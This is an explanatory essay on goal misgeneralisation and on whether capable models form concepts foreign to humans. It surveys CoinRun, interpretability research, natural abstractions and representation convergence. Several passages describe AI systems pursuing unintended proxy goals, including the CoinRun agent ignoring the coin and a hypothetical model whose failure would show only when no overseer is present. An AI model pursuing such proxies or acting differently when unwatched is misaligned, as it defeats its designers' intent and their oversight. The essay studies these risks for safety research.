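# Whether more capable AI models acquire proxy goals that human concepts cannot describe

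## Proxy goals, features and what counts as describable

Developers make most modern AI systems by training. They choose a neural network (a very large adjustable mathematical function), data or a simulated environment, and a score for good performance. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's numbers to raise the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into how neural networks work, points out that people specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. A model can learn a goal, and that goal may differ from the one its designers intended.

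The *intended goal* is what the designers wanted the system to pursue. A *proxy goal* fits the training situations as well as the intended goal does, but differs from it in other situations. Researchers usually call the failure that results when a system pursues a proxy goal *goal misgeneralisation*. One defence is *enumeration*, in which people list the likely proxy goals in advance and test the system for each. This works only for proxies that people can list. Some researchers expect AI systems, as they grow more capable, to rely increasingly on features of the world that people have no words for, and a proxy based on such a feature would be missing from the list. Others expect capable systems to converge on much the same concepts that people use.

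### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example of a proxy goal comes from a small, early experiment. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. The team used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to reward become more frequent. They trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, so that it could not succeed by memorising a few routes. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

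This differs from an ordinary breakdown because the agent remains competent. Koch and colleagues attribute an objective to a system when describing the system as pursuing that objective helps predict its behaviour. "Get to the end of the level" predicts what this agent does in the altered levels, and "get the coin" does not. That definition does not require the network to contain an explicit statement of the goal.

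Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) and scored the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline policy that picks at random among three rightward moves. Any agent that keeps moving right will hit many coins by accident, and the remaining 3.63 points could come from better dodging. In one level the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Two of the authors work for Aligned AI, a company whose proprietary remedy the paper promotes, so they had some interest in the ordinary agent doing badly. But a separate replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) produced the same behaviour.

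The failure depended heavily on the training levels. Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, and the agents ran past the coin less often as that share grew. In the replication, an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses CoinRun to explain goal misgeneralisation. The example explains the concept well, but evidence from a small game-playing network cannot establish how often large language models acquire proxy goals, or which ones.

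### What a list of tests assumes

This proxy was easy to test for once someone had thought of it. "Go to the right-hand end" is plain English and refers to something visible on the screen, and a single change to the game separates it from the intended goal. Koch and colleagues made that change to reveal the proxy, which could not be detected from the training score because both goals earned the same reward throughout training.

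"Get to the end of the level" could mean either "move right" or "reach the wall", and even in this very simple game it took an extra test to tell the two proxies apart. In a later version of the experiment, the team made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "reach the wall". The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward during training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall.

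A formal definition clarifies what enumeration adds. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, an intended goal U and a proxy V are ambiguous in training if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both. They diverge substantially if, in some situation outside training, every policy that is optimal for V does very badly by U. Neither condition depends on whether people can describe V, so V could be "move right" or some function of the pixels on the screen that nobody could put into words.

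Enumeration works only if someone has thought of V and can state it, and someone can build a situation in which V and U call for different actions. A list can therefore omit a proxy that is easy to describe because nobody thought of it. A team that never considered "move right" would have passed the CoinRun agent as sound, although two ordinary words describe the proxy.

In a toy world, researchers can list every feature that an agent's goal might depend on. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects in mazes, then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair. For agents trained without distracting objects, one score per object was enough to predict, for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, which object the agent chose more often. The list of features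 was complete because Brown and Young built the world from four colours and six shapes, all named in advance. Nobody has such a list for ordinary photographs or text.

### Features, representations and concepts

A *feature* here is a property of the input that a model represents internally and can use in its computation, such as a picture containing a left-facing curve or a sentence being in French. A *representation* is the pattern of internal activity with which the model encodes an input, in practice a long list of numbers.

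*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the most common account of how a neural network represents features. Each feature has its own direction in the space of the network's activations. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the representation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are their directions. In a well-known example using representations of single words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen".

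A list of n numbers can hold more than n features if each feature is a direction in n-dimensional space and the directions need only be *almost* at right angles to one another. The number of such directions grows exponentially with n, whereas only n directions can be exactly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues showed that when each feature is present only rarely, small networks represent more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between them. They said it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, the number of neurons in a model doesn't tightly limit how many features it can hold, whether or not people have names for them.

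Researchers use the word "feature" for several things. The list in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes single neurons, directions, components of a circuit, and the elements found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a representation into many parts, few of them active at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, which is the pattern inside the model, from the content, which is what the pattern stands for. The items listed above are all vehicles. Whether people have words for a feature depends on its content, so a researcher might locate a direction exactly and still be unable to say what it stands for.

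Some definitions of a feature would settle the question in advance. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defines a feature by what people can discern in experiments. That is practical for that study, but it rules out any feature that people cannot recognise. Elhage and colleagues considered a similar definition and thought it too narrow. Their example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If it discovered a chemical structure that helped its predictions, people might well not understand that structure at first.

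A *concept* is a way of grouping things, and both people and models can have concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. The dispute is about the machine concepts that fall outside the human set, which are hard to identify. According to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), many of the features that sparse autoencoders extract from language models do not map cleanly onto human categories. Some of these features may reflect concepts that people lack, while others may only show that the autoencoder divided the model's representation in an unhelpful place.

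The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that features matter for goals because an agent's goals depend on its model of the world. A machine that maximises paperclips, for example, must have something in it that picks out paperclips. CoinRun provides some indirect evidence for this. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second controller to decide at each step whether to let the CoinRun agent act or hand over to an expert. When the controller received the screen image, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When it received only the agent's internal representation, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and it tended to call near ledges, wherever the coin was. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's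 representation did not contain the coin. If so, the agent could not have pursued the coin as such, and during training it had never needed to tell the coin from the end of the level.

"Move right" is an awkward case for this argument because it is closer to a habit than to a property of anything on the screen. An observer can describe such a habit by watching the agent. The worry about features without names mainly concerns goals that refer to something in the world.

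### Having no word for a thing and not understanding it

"Human concepts cannot describe it" can mean several things, some far more alarming than others.

A *named concept* is one for which people already have a word or short phrase, such as "house". A *describable concept* is one that people can state in existing words, however many it takes. English has no word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, but Hewitt and colleagues convey most of its meaning as warmth and cosiness in company, sometimes with friendship. A *teachable concept* is one that people can learn to apply from examples, whether or not they can state it. Most people recognise a new colleague's voice after a few telephone calls. Hardly anyone could describe the voice well enough for a stranger to recognise it, but the stranger could learn to do so from a few recordings. Every named concept is also describable, and every describable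 concept is also teachable.

The most extreme concepts are those that no person could grasp from any number of examples. It is hard to find a definite case. The usual candidates come from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people may not notice, but enough to make a model misclassify them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) mentions one interpretation, that the alterations carry features that are meaningful to models but not to humans. This doesn't prove that the features are beyond human grasp, because people who see nothing in such an image at first might still learn to recognize them. A failed attempt to teach people might only mean that the examples were bad or the lessons too short.

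"Humans lack a word for it" is a much weaker claim than "humans could not understand it". Every language lacks words that some other language has, and trades coin new ones all the time. Readers could easily take the title of Hewitt and colleagues' paper for the stronger claim, but most of the paper's argument supports the weaker one. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words, which helps only if people can learn what the words mean, and they say that the concept has to lie within the learner's reach. They also grant that a natural-language description may be possible for any concept, and object mainly that it could be long and cumbersome. In their chess example, researchers taught grandmasters concepts from the program AlphaZero that people lacked but could learn. They go further only in passing, when they predict that people will not be able to reason about adversarial examples.

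This difference affects how proxies can be listed. A describable proxy can be listed as a written description, if somebody thinks of it. A proxy that can be taught but not described could be listed as a set of examples, and a person who had studied them could judge whether the proxy and the intended goal conflict in a given test. Human judgement fails entirely only when nobody could grasp the proxy.

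### Three questions in one

The worry that capable models acquire proxy goals that people cannot describe is justified only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

Do capable models represent features that fall outside human concepts? If so, do people merely lack names for those features, or could no one understand them? These questions concern the model's internals, and most of the available measurements are relevant to them.

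A model could learn to represent many strange features during training without acquiring any of them as a goal, and having many candidate proxies does not by itself make any one of them likely. In CoinRun, the agent did acquire a proxy goal, but it was one of the simplest available in the game.

A list of tests might sometimes catch a proxy goal that has no name. Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent even though the first description of its goal was slightly wrong, because a test for "get to the end of the level" also catches "move right". In the same way, a model with an unnamed proxy might fail a test designed for the closest goal that people can describe. How often that would happen is an empirical question.

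A model's *capability* is what it can do, while its *scale* is its size, training data and computing power. The two usually rise together, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest go players, in 2016 with networks far smaller than today's language models. Hewitt and colleagues answer a claim about scale with one about capability. They oppose the view that larger models with more data will come to share people's concepts, and argue that machines that outperform people will move away from those concepts. Both could be true if models move closer to human concepts as they approach human skill and away from them once they exceed it. Most studies vary scale, because developers often release one model in several sizes that anyone can compare. Their results apply to systems well beyond human ability only if the trend continues past human level.

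## The case that capable models outgrow human concepts

### A curve that rises and then falls

In 2019 Chris Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes his graph of how easily people can interpret a model against how strong the model is. Very simple models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, for example, each input has one coefficient that shows how much it counts. Interpretability then drops for somewhat larger models. Olah's theory was that these models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that only roughly track the real thing. As models grow stronger still, their concepts become crisper and easier to recognise. Olah expected this improvement to continue until about human-level performance. After that, he thought, the concepts would stay crisp but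 become alien, and interpretability would fall again.

Olah had some experience to support the rise in interpretability. He had found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker one from 2012. The later fall in interpretability was a conjecture about systems nobody had yet built. Hubinger warned that the post was his interpretation of Olah's beliefs, although Olah called it "pretty accurate" in a comment.

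Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, thought the evidence for the rise was weak too. Image classifiers seemed to use concepts close to human ones, but researchers did not know how the networks built them. When researchers searched widely for the image that most strongly activated a given neuron, they often got pictures that resembled nothing. Filan also pointed out that people can fail to find the concepts a system uses even when those concepts are simple, as happens to neuroscientists studying human brains. A fall in interpretability could therefore mean that a model's concepts have become foreign to humans, or only that the tools for finding them have stopped working.

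Olah used "alien" to mean hard for people to learn, not beyond human understanding. When a reader asked where on the graph he would put AlphaGo Zero, a go program stronger than any person, Olah replied that he could only speculate, but that the program must have abstractions that human players lack. He said much the same of ordinary image classifiers, which had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped that people could understand the go program's abstractions with effort. On the falling part of the curve, he expected abstractions that are very useful once mastered but take more and more work to learn.

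Hubinger disagreed about the final fall in the curve, which he thought was an artefact of assuming an unaided human overseer. For an "amplified" overseer, such as a person using AI systems to help interpret the model, interpretability might keep rising or level off somewhere high. That may be right, but it would change how proxies are enumerated. If the AI systems can represent a proxy that the person can't, the person has to rely on the systems' report of it, and someone then has to check the systems.

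Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, reached a similar view before he knew of Olah's. He guessed that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they came to use human concepts, and that even systems ten times more intelligent than people would probably use concepts people could understand. He thought much stronger systems would later find better concepts that are alien to us. Olah put this turning point at about human level, much earlier than Shah did. Their difference is hard to test because nobody has a scale that defines "ten times more intelligent".

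### Why better concepts might be foreign

*Some thoughts on human abstractions* makes the basic argument with the example of a model that predicts what a camera will record next. Some facts that people don't understand would help with those predictions, so a good enough predictor should learn them, even though people could not have supplied the correct labels to teach it.

In the post's next example, the camera watches a person who sorts objects into trees and non-trees. To predict what the person will do, the model needs something that corresponds to the person's verdict. A good enough fake tree fools the person, so "this person would call it a tree" differs from "it is a tree". A system trained on the person's verdicts could end up pursuing the verdict, which is a proxy goal that anyone can describe. Strong prediction produces proxies like this one as well as proxies that human concepts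 cannot describe.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* adds two more reasons to expect foreign concepts. There may be many workable ways to divide up the world, and people may have settled on theirs because of human needs and brains. The world's basic structure may also differ greatly from our everyday picture of it, in which case a more accurate model would have to move away from that picture. But the essay also notes that exotic concepts can take a lot of computation to use and are not always needed, as when predicting where a cannonball will land without quantum mechanics.

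The essay applies the final fall in Olah's curve to theoretical concepts and to concepts that people invent for a particular purpose, but not to concepts of everyday objects. People have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics since the time of the ancient Greeks, but their concept of a dog has changed little, and there may be no better features for recognising dogs than the ones they already use. "Pawn" is an example of a concept invented for a purpose, since nobody would arrive at it without first having the game of chess. An AI system working in a field that people have hardly explored might invent many such concepts.

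These arguments rest on analogies with the history of science, and the essay contains no measurements. But if they are right, the risk of a proxy goal that nobody can describe depends on the work a system does, and would be higher for a system that searches for new materials than for one that tidies a kitchen.

### Concepts that only look shared

Hewitt and colleagues describe two sets of concepts, H for human concepts and M for machine concepts. Some concepts appear to lie in both sets, but Hewitt and colleagues expect that close inspection would show differences between the human and machine versions even of these. They offer this as a premise and do not test it.

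Hewitt and colleagues use the example of the "sentiment neuron", a single language-model unit that OpenAI researchers reported in 2017. Its activity tracked fairly well whether a piece of text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would add a small M to the obvious label, *sentiment*, as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out.

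If this view is right, a tester could misjudge even a proxy that seems to match a human concept. If a model pursues the machine version of sentiment and the tester checks for the human version, the test will work where the two agree but may miss cases where they differ. However, a unit may match a human concept only loosely because the model hasn't learned the concept well, and a better model might match it more closely. Olah's theory that weaker models have confused concepts predicts this improvement.

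Hewitt and colleagues call the opposing view "automatic convergence". Its supporters point out that the overlap between human concepts (H) and machine concepts (M) has grown quickly. A few years ago, models could barely write a coherent paragraph, and now they write poetry and code. If the trend continues, they argue, the remaining differences should eventually disappear as developers scale models up.

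Hewitt and colleagues accept that the gap may have seemed to narrow as machines approached human performance, but they deny that it will close. One reason is that models still behave in ways that people can't reason about. For example, a single meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change the response, and nobody can yet explain why. The other reason is that developers are building systems that outperform people, as AlphaFold and AlphaGo already do in their fields. Hewitt and colleagues expect such systems to widen the gap, because people don't yet know how to do the things that only these systems can do.

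The odd prompts are evidence of a difference between models and people today, but they are little evidence of whether it will grow or shrink, since they could be defects that better training will remove. The argument from superhuman performance is more serious, but outperforming people doesn't necessarily require concepts they lack. A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division without using any concept that a schoolchild lacks. An AI system might likewise outperform people using concepts they already have, because it works faster, remembers more or searches further ahead. Only an examination of its internals could show whether it also uses concepts that people lack.

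### Going round human concepts

Olah, Shah, and Hewitt and colleagues all allow that models may come closer to human concepts as they approach human skill. A commenter on Shah's newsletter disagreed, objecting that Shah's reasoning treats possible concepts as if they lay along a line from poor to human to superhuman, so that a learner must pass through human concepts as it improves. But specifying a concept takes a great deal of information, so the space of concepts probably has many dimensions, and a model could improve without passing through the human ones. At human-level skill, a model needs concepts about as useful as human concepts, but they could be quite different.

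The number of possible concepts is huge even for tiny images. A grid of three by three pixels, each black or white, can show 2⁹ = 512 different pictures. If a concept is the set of pictures it applies to, there are 2⁵¹² possible concepts, a number with 155 digits. Real photographs have millions of pixels, so they allow far more. But nearly all of these concepts are useless for predicting anything, so the commenter's argument also requires that many different sets of concepts be about as useful as the human one.

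The commenter tried to show that there are alien concepts only as useful as human ones. Shah had granted that better alien concepts probably exist. The commenter proposed making one of these slightly worse by changing which edge cases it covers, as one might change "bird" to exclude ostriches and include the platypus. With enough of these changes, the concept would be only as useful as the human one but still different from it. Another participant replied that this overlooks how hard the alien concept is to find. If people haven't found it because they lack the data or computing power, a model with similar resources won't find it either, and making the concept worse doesn't make it easier to find.

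As evidence, the commenter pointed to photographs that fool image classifiers. One classifier mistook a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion, an error that is unusual for a person but not ridiculous. The other participant answered that such classifiers do have recognisable simple features, such as edge and curve detectors, and that their stranger high-level features are just poor ones that are good enough for a narrow test. The commenter replied that small children ought then to have similarly poor concepts. Comparing classifiers with children is a useful test because it separates immature concepts from different ones. If the classifiers' concepts turned out to be unlike children's without being uniformly worse, that would be fairly strong evidence of more than one route to human-level skill.

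The commenter also noted that people could struggle to understand a system even if most of its concepts were familiar. If a third of its concepts were cruder than ours, a third about the same and a third more advanced, the familiar third would not be enough to explain what the system does.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a related argument about abilities. It rejects the idea that AI progresses in a line from narrow skills to human-level intelligence to superintelligence, and argues that AI systems are more likely to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others. Such a system has no single position on the horizontal axis of Olah's graph, so "about human level" doesn't identify a definite turning point. But uneven ability doesn't have to come from foreign concepts, since a student who has read only half the syllabus has it too.

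### Predicting people in foreign terms

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), John Wentworth's best guess is that ontologies are his main point of disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks advanced AI will very probably be disastrous. An *ontology* is the set of basic categories in which a system models the world. According to Wentworth, Yudkowsky expects AI systems to have fundamentally alien ontologies, at least where it matters, and rejects the idea of natural abstractions, which holds that the structure of the world leads many different learners to the same concepts. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's position a probability of perhaps 10–20%.

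If Yudkowsky is right, a faithful translation of a human concept into a system's own terms would be very long, and developers would need great precision to instil it. Wentworth adds that systems' ontologies would, if anything, become more alien as the systems grew more powerful. But the passage he quotes from Yudkowsky applies to GPT-3, a language model far below human level at most tasks, whose contents Yudkowsky thought "very likely, incredibly alien". On Olah's curve, alien concepts appear only beyond human level. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore broader than Olah's, and existing models can provide direct evidence about it.

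Yudkowsky was more moderate when he replied in the comments, as another commenter, Martin Randall, pointed out. He expected an AI system's ontology to partly match the human one for predicting the natural world, and would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in it. He expected less of a match for concepts tied to actions, and much less for concepts that depend on the system's own internals. For example, people call something "easy to understand" partly because of how human minds work, and an AI system might have no such category. Yudkowsky thinks human values depend heavily on such concepts. He also guessed that his disagreement with Wentworth came more from his doubt that current training methods can reliably give a system any goal its builders choose.

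Lucius Bushnaq gave a reason to expect that even an unfamiliar mind would have concepts of human values. People describe themselves in terms of their values, and those descriptions influence what they do. Representing the values people profess would therefore help a system that has to predict them, even if people often fail to live up to those values.

A participant in the discussion other than Wentworth or Yudkowsky gave the example of a model that predicts the world by calculating how quantum fields, the basic entities of particle physics, change over time. The model represents a person only as a pattern of fluctuations in those fields. Suppose developers train it to reproduce a wise philosopher's judgements, and it learns to predict all of them. The developers hope it has learned how the philosopher thinks, but it might instead have learned to track the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's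 room, or the transistors in a computer that stores the philosopher's works.

During training, all of these give the same answers. If the philosopher then leaves the room, or someone reorganises the computer's memory, the model goes on tracking the same air or the same transistors, even though they no longer contain any philosophy. It now pursues a definite mathematical function that corresponds to nothing people would recognise or value. The participant offered this example as a worst case and admitted that nobody could run such a model, because the computation is intractable.

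Ordinary English can describe the model's proxy goal as "the sound waves in that part of the room", but hardly anyone would think to list it as a possible proxy. Even a model with a thoroughly foreign ontology can acquire a proxy goal that people can describe.

Another participant objected that the example conflates foreign concepts with poor generalisation. A model with everyday concepts could also learn the wrong goal, and one that represents the world as quantum fields could generalise well. Developers normally hold back some data to check for such failures. The first participant answered that the failure would appear only when no overseer was present, and that experimenters cannot recreate this condition because they are overseers. The objection is largely right. Foreign concepts increase the number of possible proxies, but the example simply assumes that training selects a bad one.

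A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that a completely foreign ontology would also be a disadvantage. A system with no counterpart to human concepts could not understand our books, so it could not learn about electrons from them. It would have to work out science and technology from scratch, with slow experiments. Any system that learns quickly from human writing must have some grasp of human concepts, even if it also has others.

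### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out a complete argument from growing capability to proxies that no list would contain. It needs five premises:

1. As a model gets better at a task, it represents more of the features that help with the task. *This is empirical.*
2. Beyond human skill, a growing share of those features falls outside the concepts people already have. *This is empirical.*
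3. People cannot describe some of those features, and cannot learn to recognise them from examples at a cost they would be willing to pay. *This is empirical, although the acceptable cost is partly a matter of choice.*
4. Training sometimes gives a model a proxy goal that depends on such a feature, and this does not become rarer as models improve. *This is empirical.*
5. People can list only those proxies that they can describe or can teach one another to recognise. *This follows from what enumeration is.*

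If all five are true, more capable models will acquire proxy goals that are missing from any list people could make.

Most of the writers focus on the second premise. They say less about the third, and Olah's hope that people could master a Go program's abstractions with effort counts against a strong version of it. They offer the least support for the fourth, although Yudkowsky's comment suggests one way it could be true. If a system has no concept that matches the intended goal, any goal it acquires must be a different one, built from the concepts it does have.

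## The case that capable models converge on shared concepts

The argument that models could acquire proxy goals nobody could list assumes that capable models move beyond human concepts and that people cannot learn some of the concepts those models find. Researchers who expect convergence doubt one or both of these claims, but they disagree about why learners would converge. Some think the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so any sufficiently capable learner will find them. Others think learners converge because they have similar data and face similar pressures, and may diverge when developers change the training.

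Neither view implies that capable models will have the intended goals. The CoinRun agent learned to move right instead of pursuing the coin, and "move right" is as ordinary a concept as "coin". Convergence would make proxy goals easier for people to describe, and so to list, but would not by itself make them less common.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction summarises part of the world and leaves out most of the detail. A metal gear contains a vast number of atoms, but an engineer needs only the angle it has turned through to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Wentworth (2021) proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that a short summary of a physical system usually contains nearly all the information about it that is relevant far away, that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive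 at about the same ones.

Part of the reason capable models would converge on shared concepts is that chaos makes details unpredictable. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, a tiny error in the angle of one ball grows with every collision, and soon nobody can predict where any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so a person and a machine predicting the state of the box an hour later would both have little else to work with.

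Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. His long-term aim was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment so that researchers could compare them with human concepts. He once estimated a probability of about 70% that the hypothesis is true and covers the things people care about, such as trees and other people, and he later raised this to at least 85%. He was less sure that it covers human values, because they differ so much between cultures. A capable model may therefore be more likely to share the concepts in an intended goal about trees than in one about what is good for somebody.

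### Natural latents and the biased coin

A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. For example, people see only a coin's tosses and infer its bias from them. Two agents can make identical predictions with quite different latent variables, so matching predictions do not prove matching concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out the conditions under which one agent can be certain that another agent's latent variable determines its own.

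Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what the agents observe, and let Λ be a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Each part alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. If one part is missing, the other still reveals Λ.

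Mediation ensures that Λ includes everything the two parts have in common, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. It can be determined from any fairly large region of the gas, and two well-separated regions have almost nothing else in common.

Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the first batch contains 700 heads, she should expect about 700 in the second. But if she already knew that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, she would learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. The bias therefore meets the mediation condition exactly. It meets the redundancy condition approximately, because the share of heads in either batch will usually be within about three percentage points of the true bias.

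The size of the batches matters. If each batch were a single toss, the bias would still explain everything the two tosses had in common, but nobody could work out the bias from one toss, and two single tosses have no good natural latent.

If Alice's latent variable Λ is natural, any latent variable M that another agent, Bob, uses to explain the link between X₁ and X₂ must determine Λ. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so anything Alice calculates from X₁ alone is also independent, given M, of anything she calculates from X₂ alone. Since she can calculate Λ from either, Λ must be independent of itself given M, which is possible only if M leaves no uncertainty about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell prove the result with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof.

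The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose Alice wants to know only which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, unless the bias is very close to one half. A batch fixes the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the answer is in doubt for only about 6% of the possible biases. For those, the uncertainty is close to one bit, the amount in a fair coin toss. This suggests an average of about 0.06 bits, and an exact calculation gives 0.058, which is the redundancy error. Bob might never think about "bias" and might describe the coin by how its metal is distributed. If his description fully explains what the batches have in common, the mediation error is zero. The theorem then limits the uncertainty that his description leaves about Alice's answer to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy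 error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use the whole record of the first batch, X₁, as his latent variable, because someone who has that record learns nothing new about the second batch, X₂, by looking at the first again. For the guarantee to hold in this case, Alice must be able to recover her variable from X₁ alone. Bob could also choose the second batch, so she must be able to recover it from X₂ alone too.

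### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, that they divide their observations into the same parts, and that each agent's latent variable explains everything the parts have in common. It also assumes that a natural latent exists, which is not always the case.

The assumption of equal predictions is most problematic for systems more capable than people. An AI system might agree with doctors about how a fever will develop but be much better than they are at predicting from a scan who will fall ill. The theorem could apply to the fever predictions, but it guarantees nothing about the concepts that give the system its advantage with the scan, which are the ones Hewitt and colleagues worry about.

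The guarantee also applies in only one direction. If people's concept of a tree is natural, a system that predicts the same observations and explains the links between them must have the information needed to pick out trees. The system may also have other latent variables, and if these are not natural, people's concepts need not determine them. A proxy goal could depend on one of these variables.

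Even where a translation exists, it may be hard to find. A record of 1,000 coin tosses determines which side came up more often, but finding out requires counting them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which latent variables. They also give an intuitive reason to expect many systems to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains what the parts share, which suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest summary that every part reveals, which suits a system that has to cope with unreliable inputs. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't prove that neural networks learn natural latents.

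### Unfamiliar concepts that people could still learn

People who have never encountered snow probably have no concept of it, but if they travel somewhere snowy, they recognise at once that it is a distinct kind of thing. Wentworth expects unfamiliar AI concepts to be much the same. A system with different data may use concepts that people lack, but he thinks they will still be of a kind that people can use, so they could be taught even if nobody had a name for them. Olah's curve is less encouraging, because on it the concepts of superhuman systems take more and more work to learn.

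Wentworth makes an exception for systems with huge hardware, which could use abstractions that do not fit in a human brain. He gives no figure for how much hardware that would take. The exception could matter because the worry is greatest for the most capable systems, which tend to use the most computing power. But people can use concepts that are too big for one brain. Nobody remembers a whole tax code, but accountants apply one using books, software and colleagues.

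In *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, a 2024 dialogue, Wentworth and Lorell discuss the possibility that people already use some concepts internally that they cannot point to with words. A proxy goal based on such a concept would be familiar to everybody, but testers could describe it only by listing examples.

### Three reasons from machine learning

While Wentworth's case for convergence starts from the physical world, another starts from how neural networks learn. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The idea has roots in computer vision. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a 2021 paper called it the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which perhaps all successful models are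 alike, while each failure is different. Huh and colleagues give three reasons for convergence, which Towards Data Science's *How major reasoning models converge to the same brain* summarises as task generality, model capacity and a bias towards simplicity.

The more tasks a model must perform, the fewer ways of representing its input will work for all of them. A model that only has to tell cats from fish could rely on furry texture. If it must also judge the animal's size, follow it behind a fence and predict where it will run, texture is no longer enough. If each new task eliminated nine in ten of the remaining candidates, six tasks would reduce a million representations to one. Real tasks overlap, so each would eliminate fewer, but adding a task never increases the number of candidates.

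Some controlled evidence supports this reason. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* reports that models trained on several tasks developed similar geometric representations even when no two models shared a task. But certain "divergent" tasks made it harder to fit new cities into the existing representation during later training, even though the models had already practised every task.

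The best representation may be too complicated for a small network to express. In that case, small networks learn different approximations of it, while larger networks have the capacity to converge on the representation itself.

A larger network has more needlessly complicated ways to fit its data, so extra capacity alone might make models less alike. But Huh and colleagues argue that training tends to find simple fits, and that this tendency strengthens as networks grow. Simple solutions are comparatively rare, so two networks that both tend towards them are more likely to find the same one.

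Even if all three reasons are right, they mainly explain why models would become similar to each other. They imply a similarity to people only if people have reached the same solution. Human brains have limited capacity and evolved for a limited set of tasks, so people may have settled on an approximation that larger models will move beyond. In that case, the argument from capacity would support Hewitt and colleagues, because capable models would become more like each other and less like people. The similarity between models is also disputed. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes a team that questioned what the similarity scores mean.

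### Agreement that depends on shared training

Models might also agree because developers trained them on the same data. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI engineer who had trained many generative models and found that, given the same dataset and enough training, nearly all of them converged to the same point. The engineer concluded that the dataset, not the architecture, determines a model's behaviour. This is one person's impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that shared training data may explain much of the agreement between language models. *An Ontology of Representations* similarly argues that models converge on a statistical picture of the human-scale world as already filtered by human instruments and theories.

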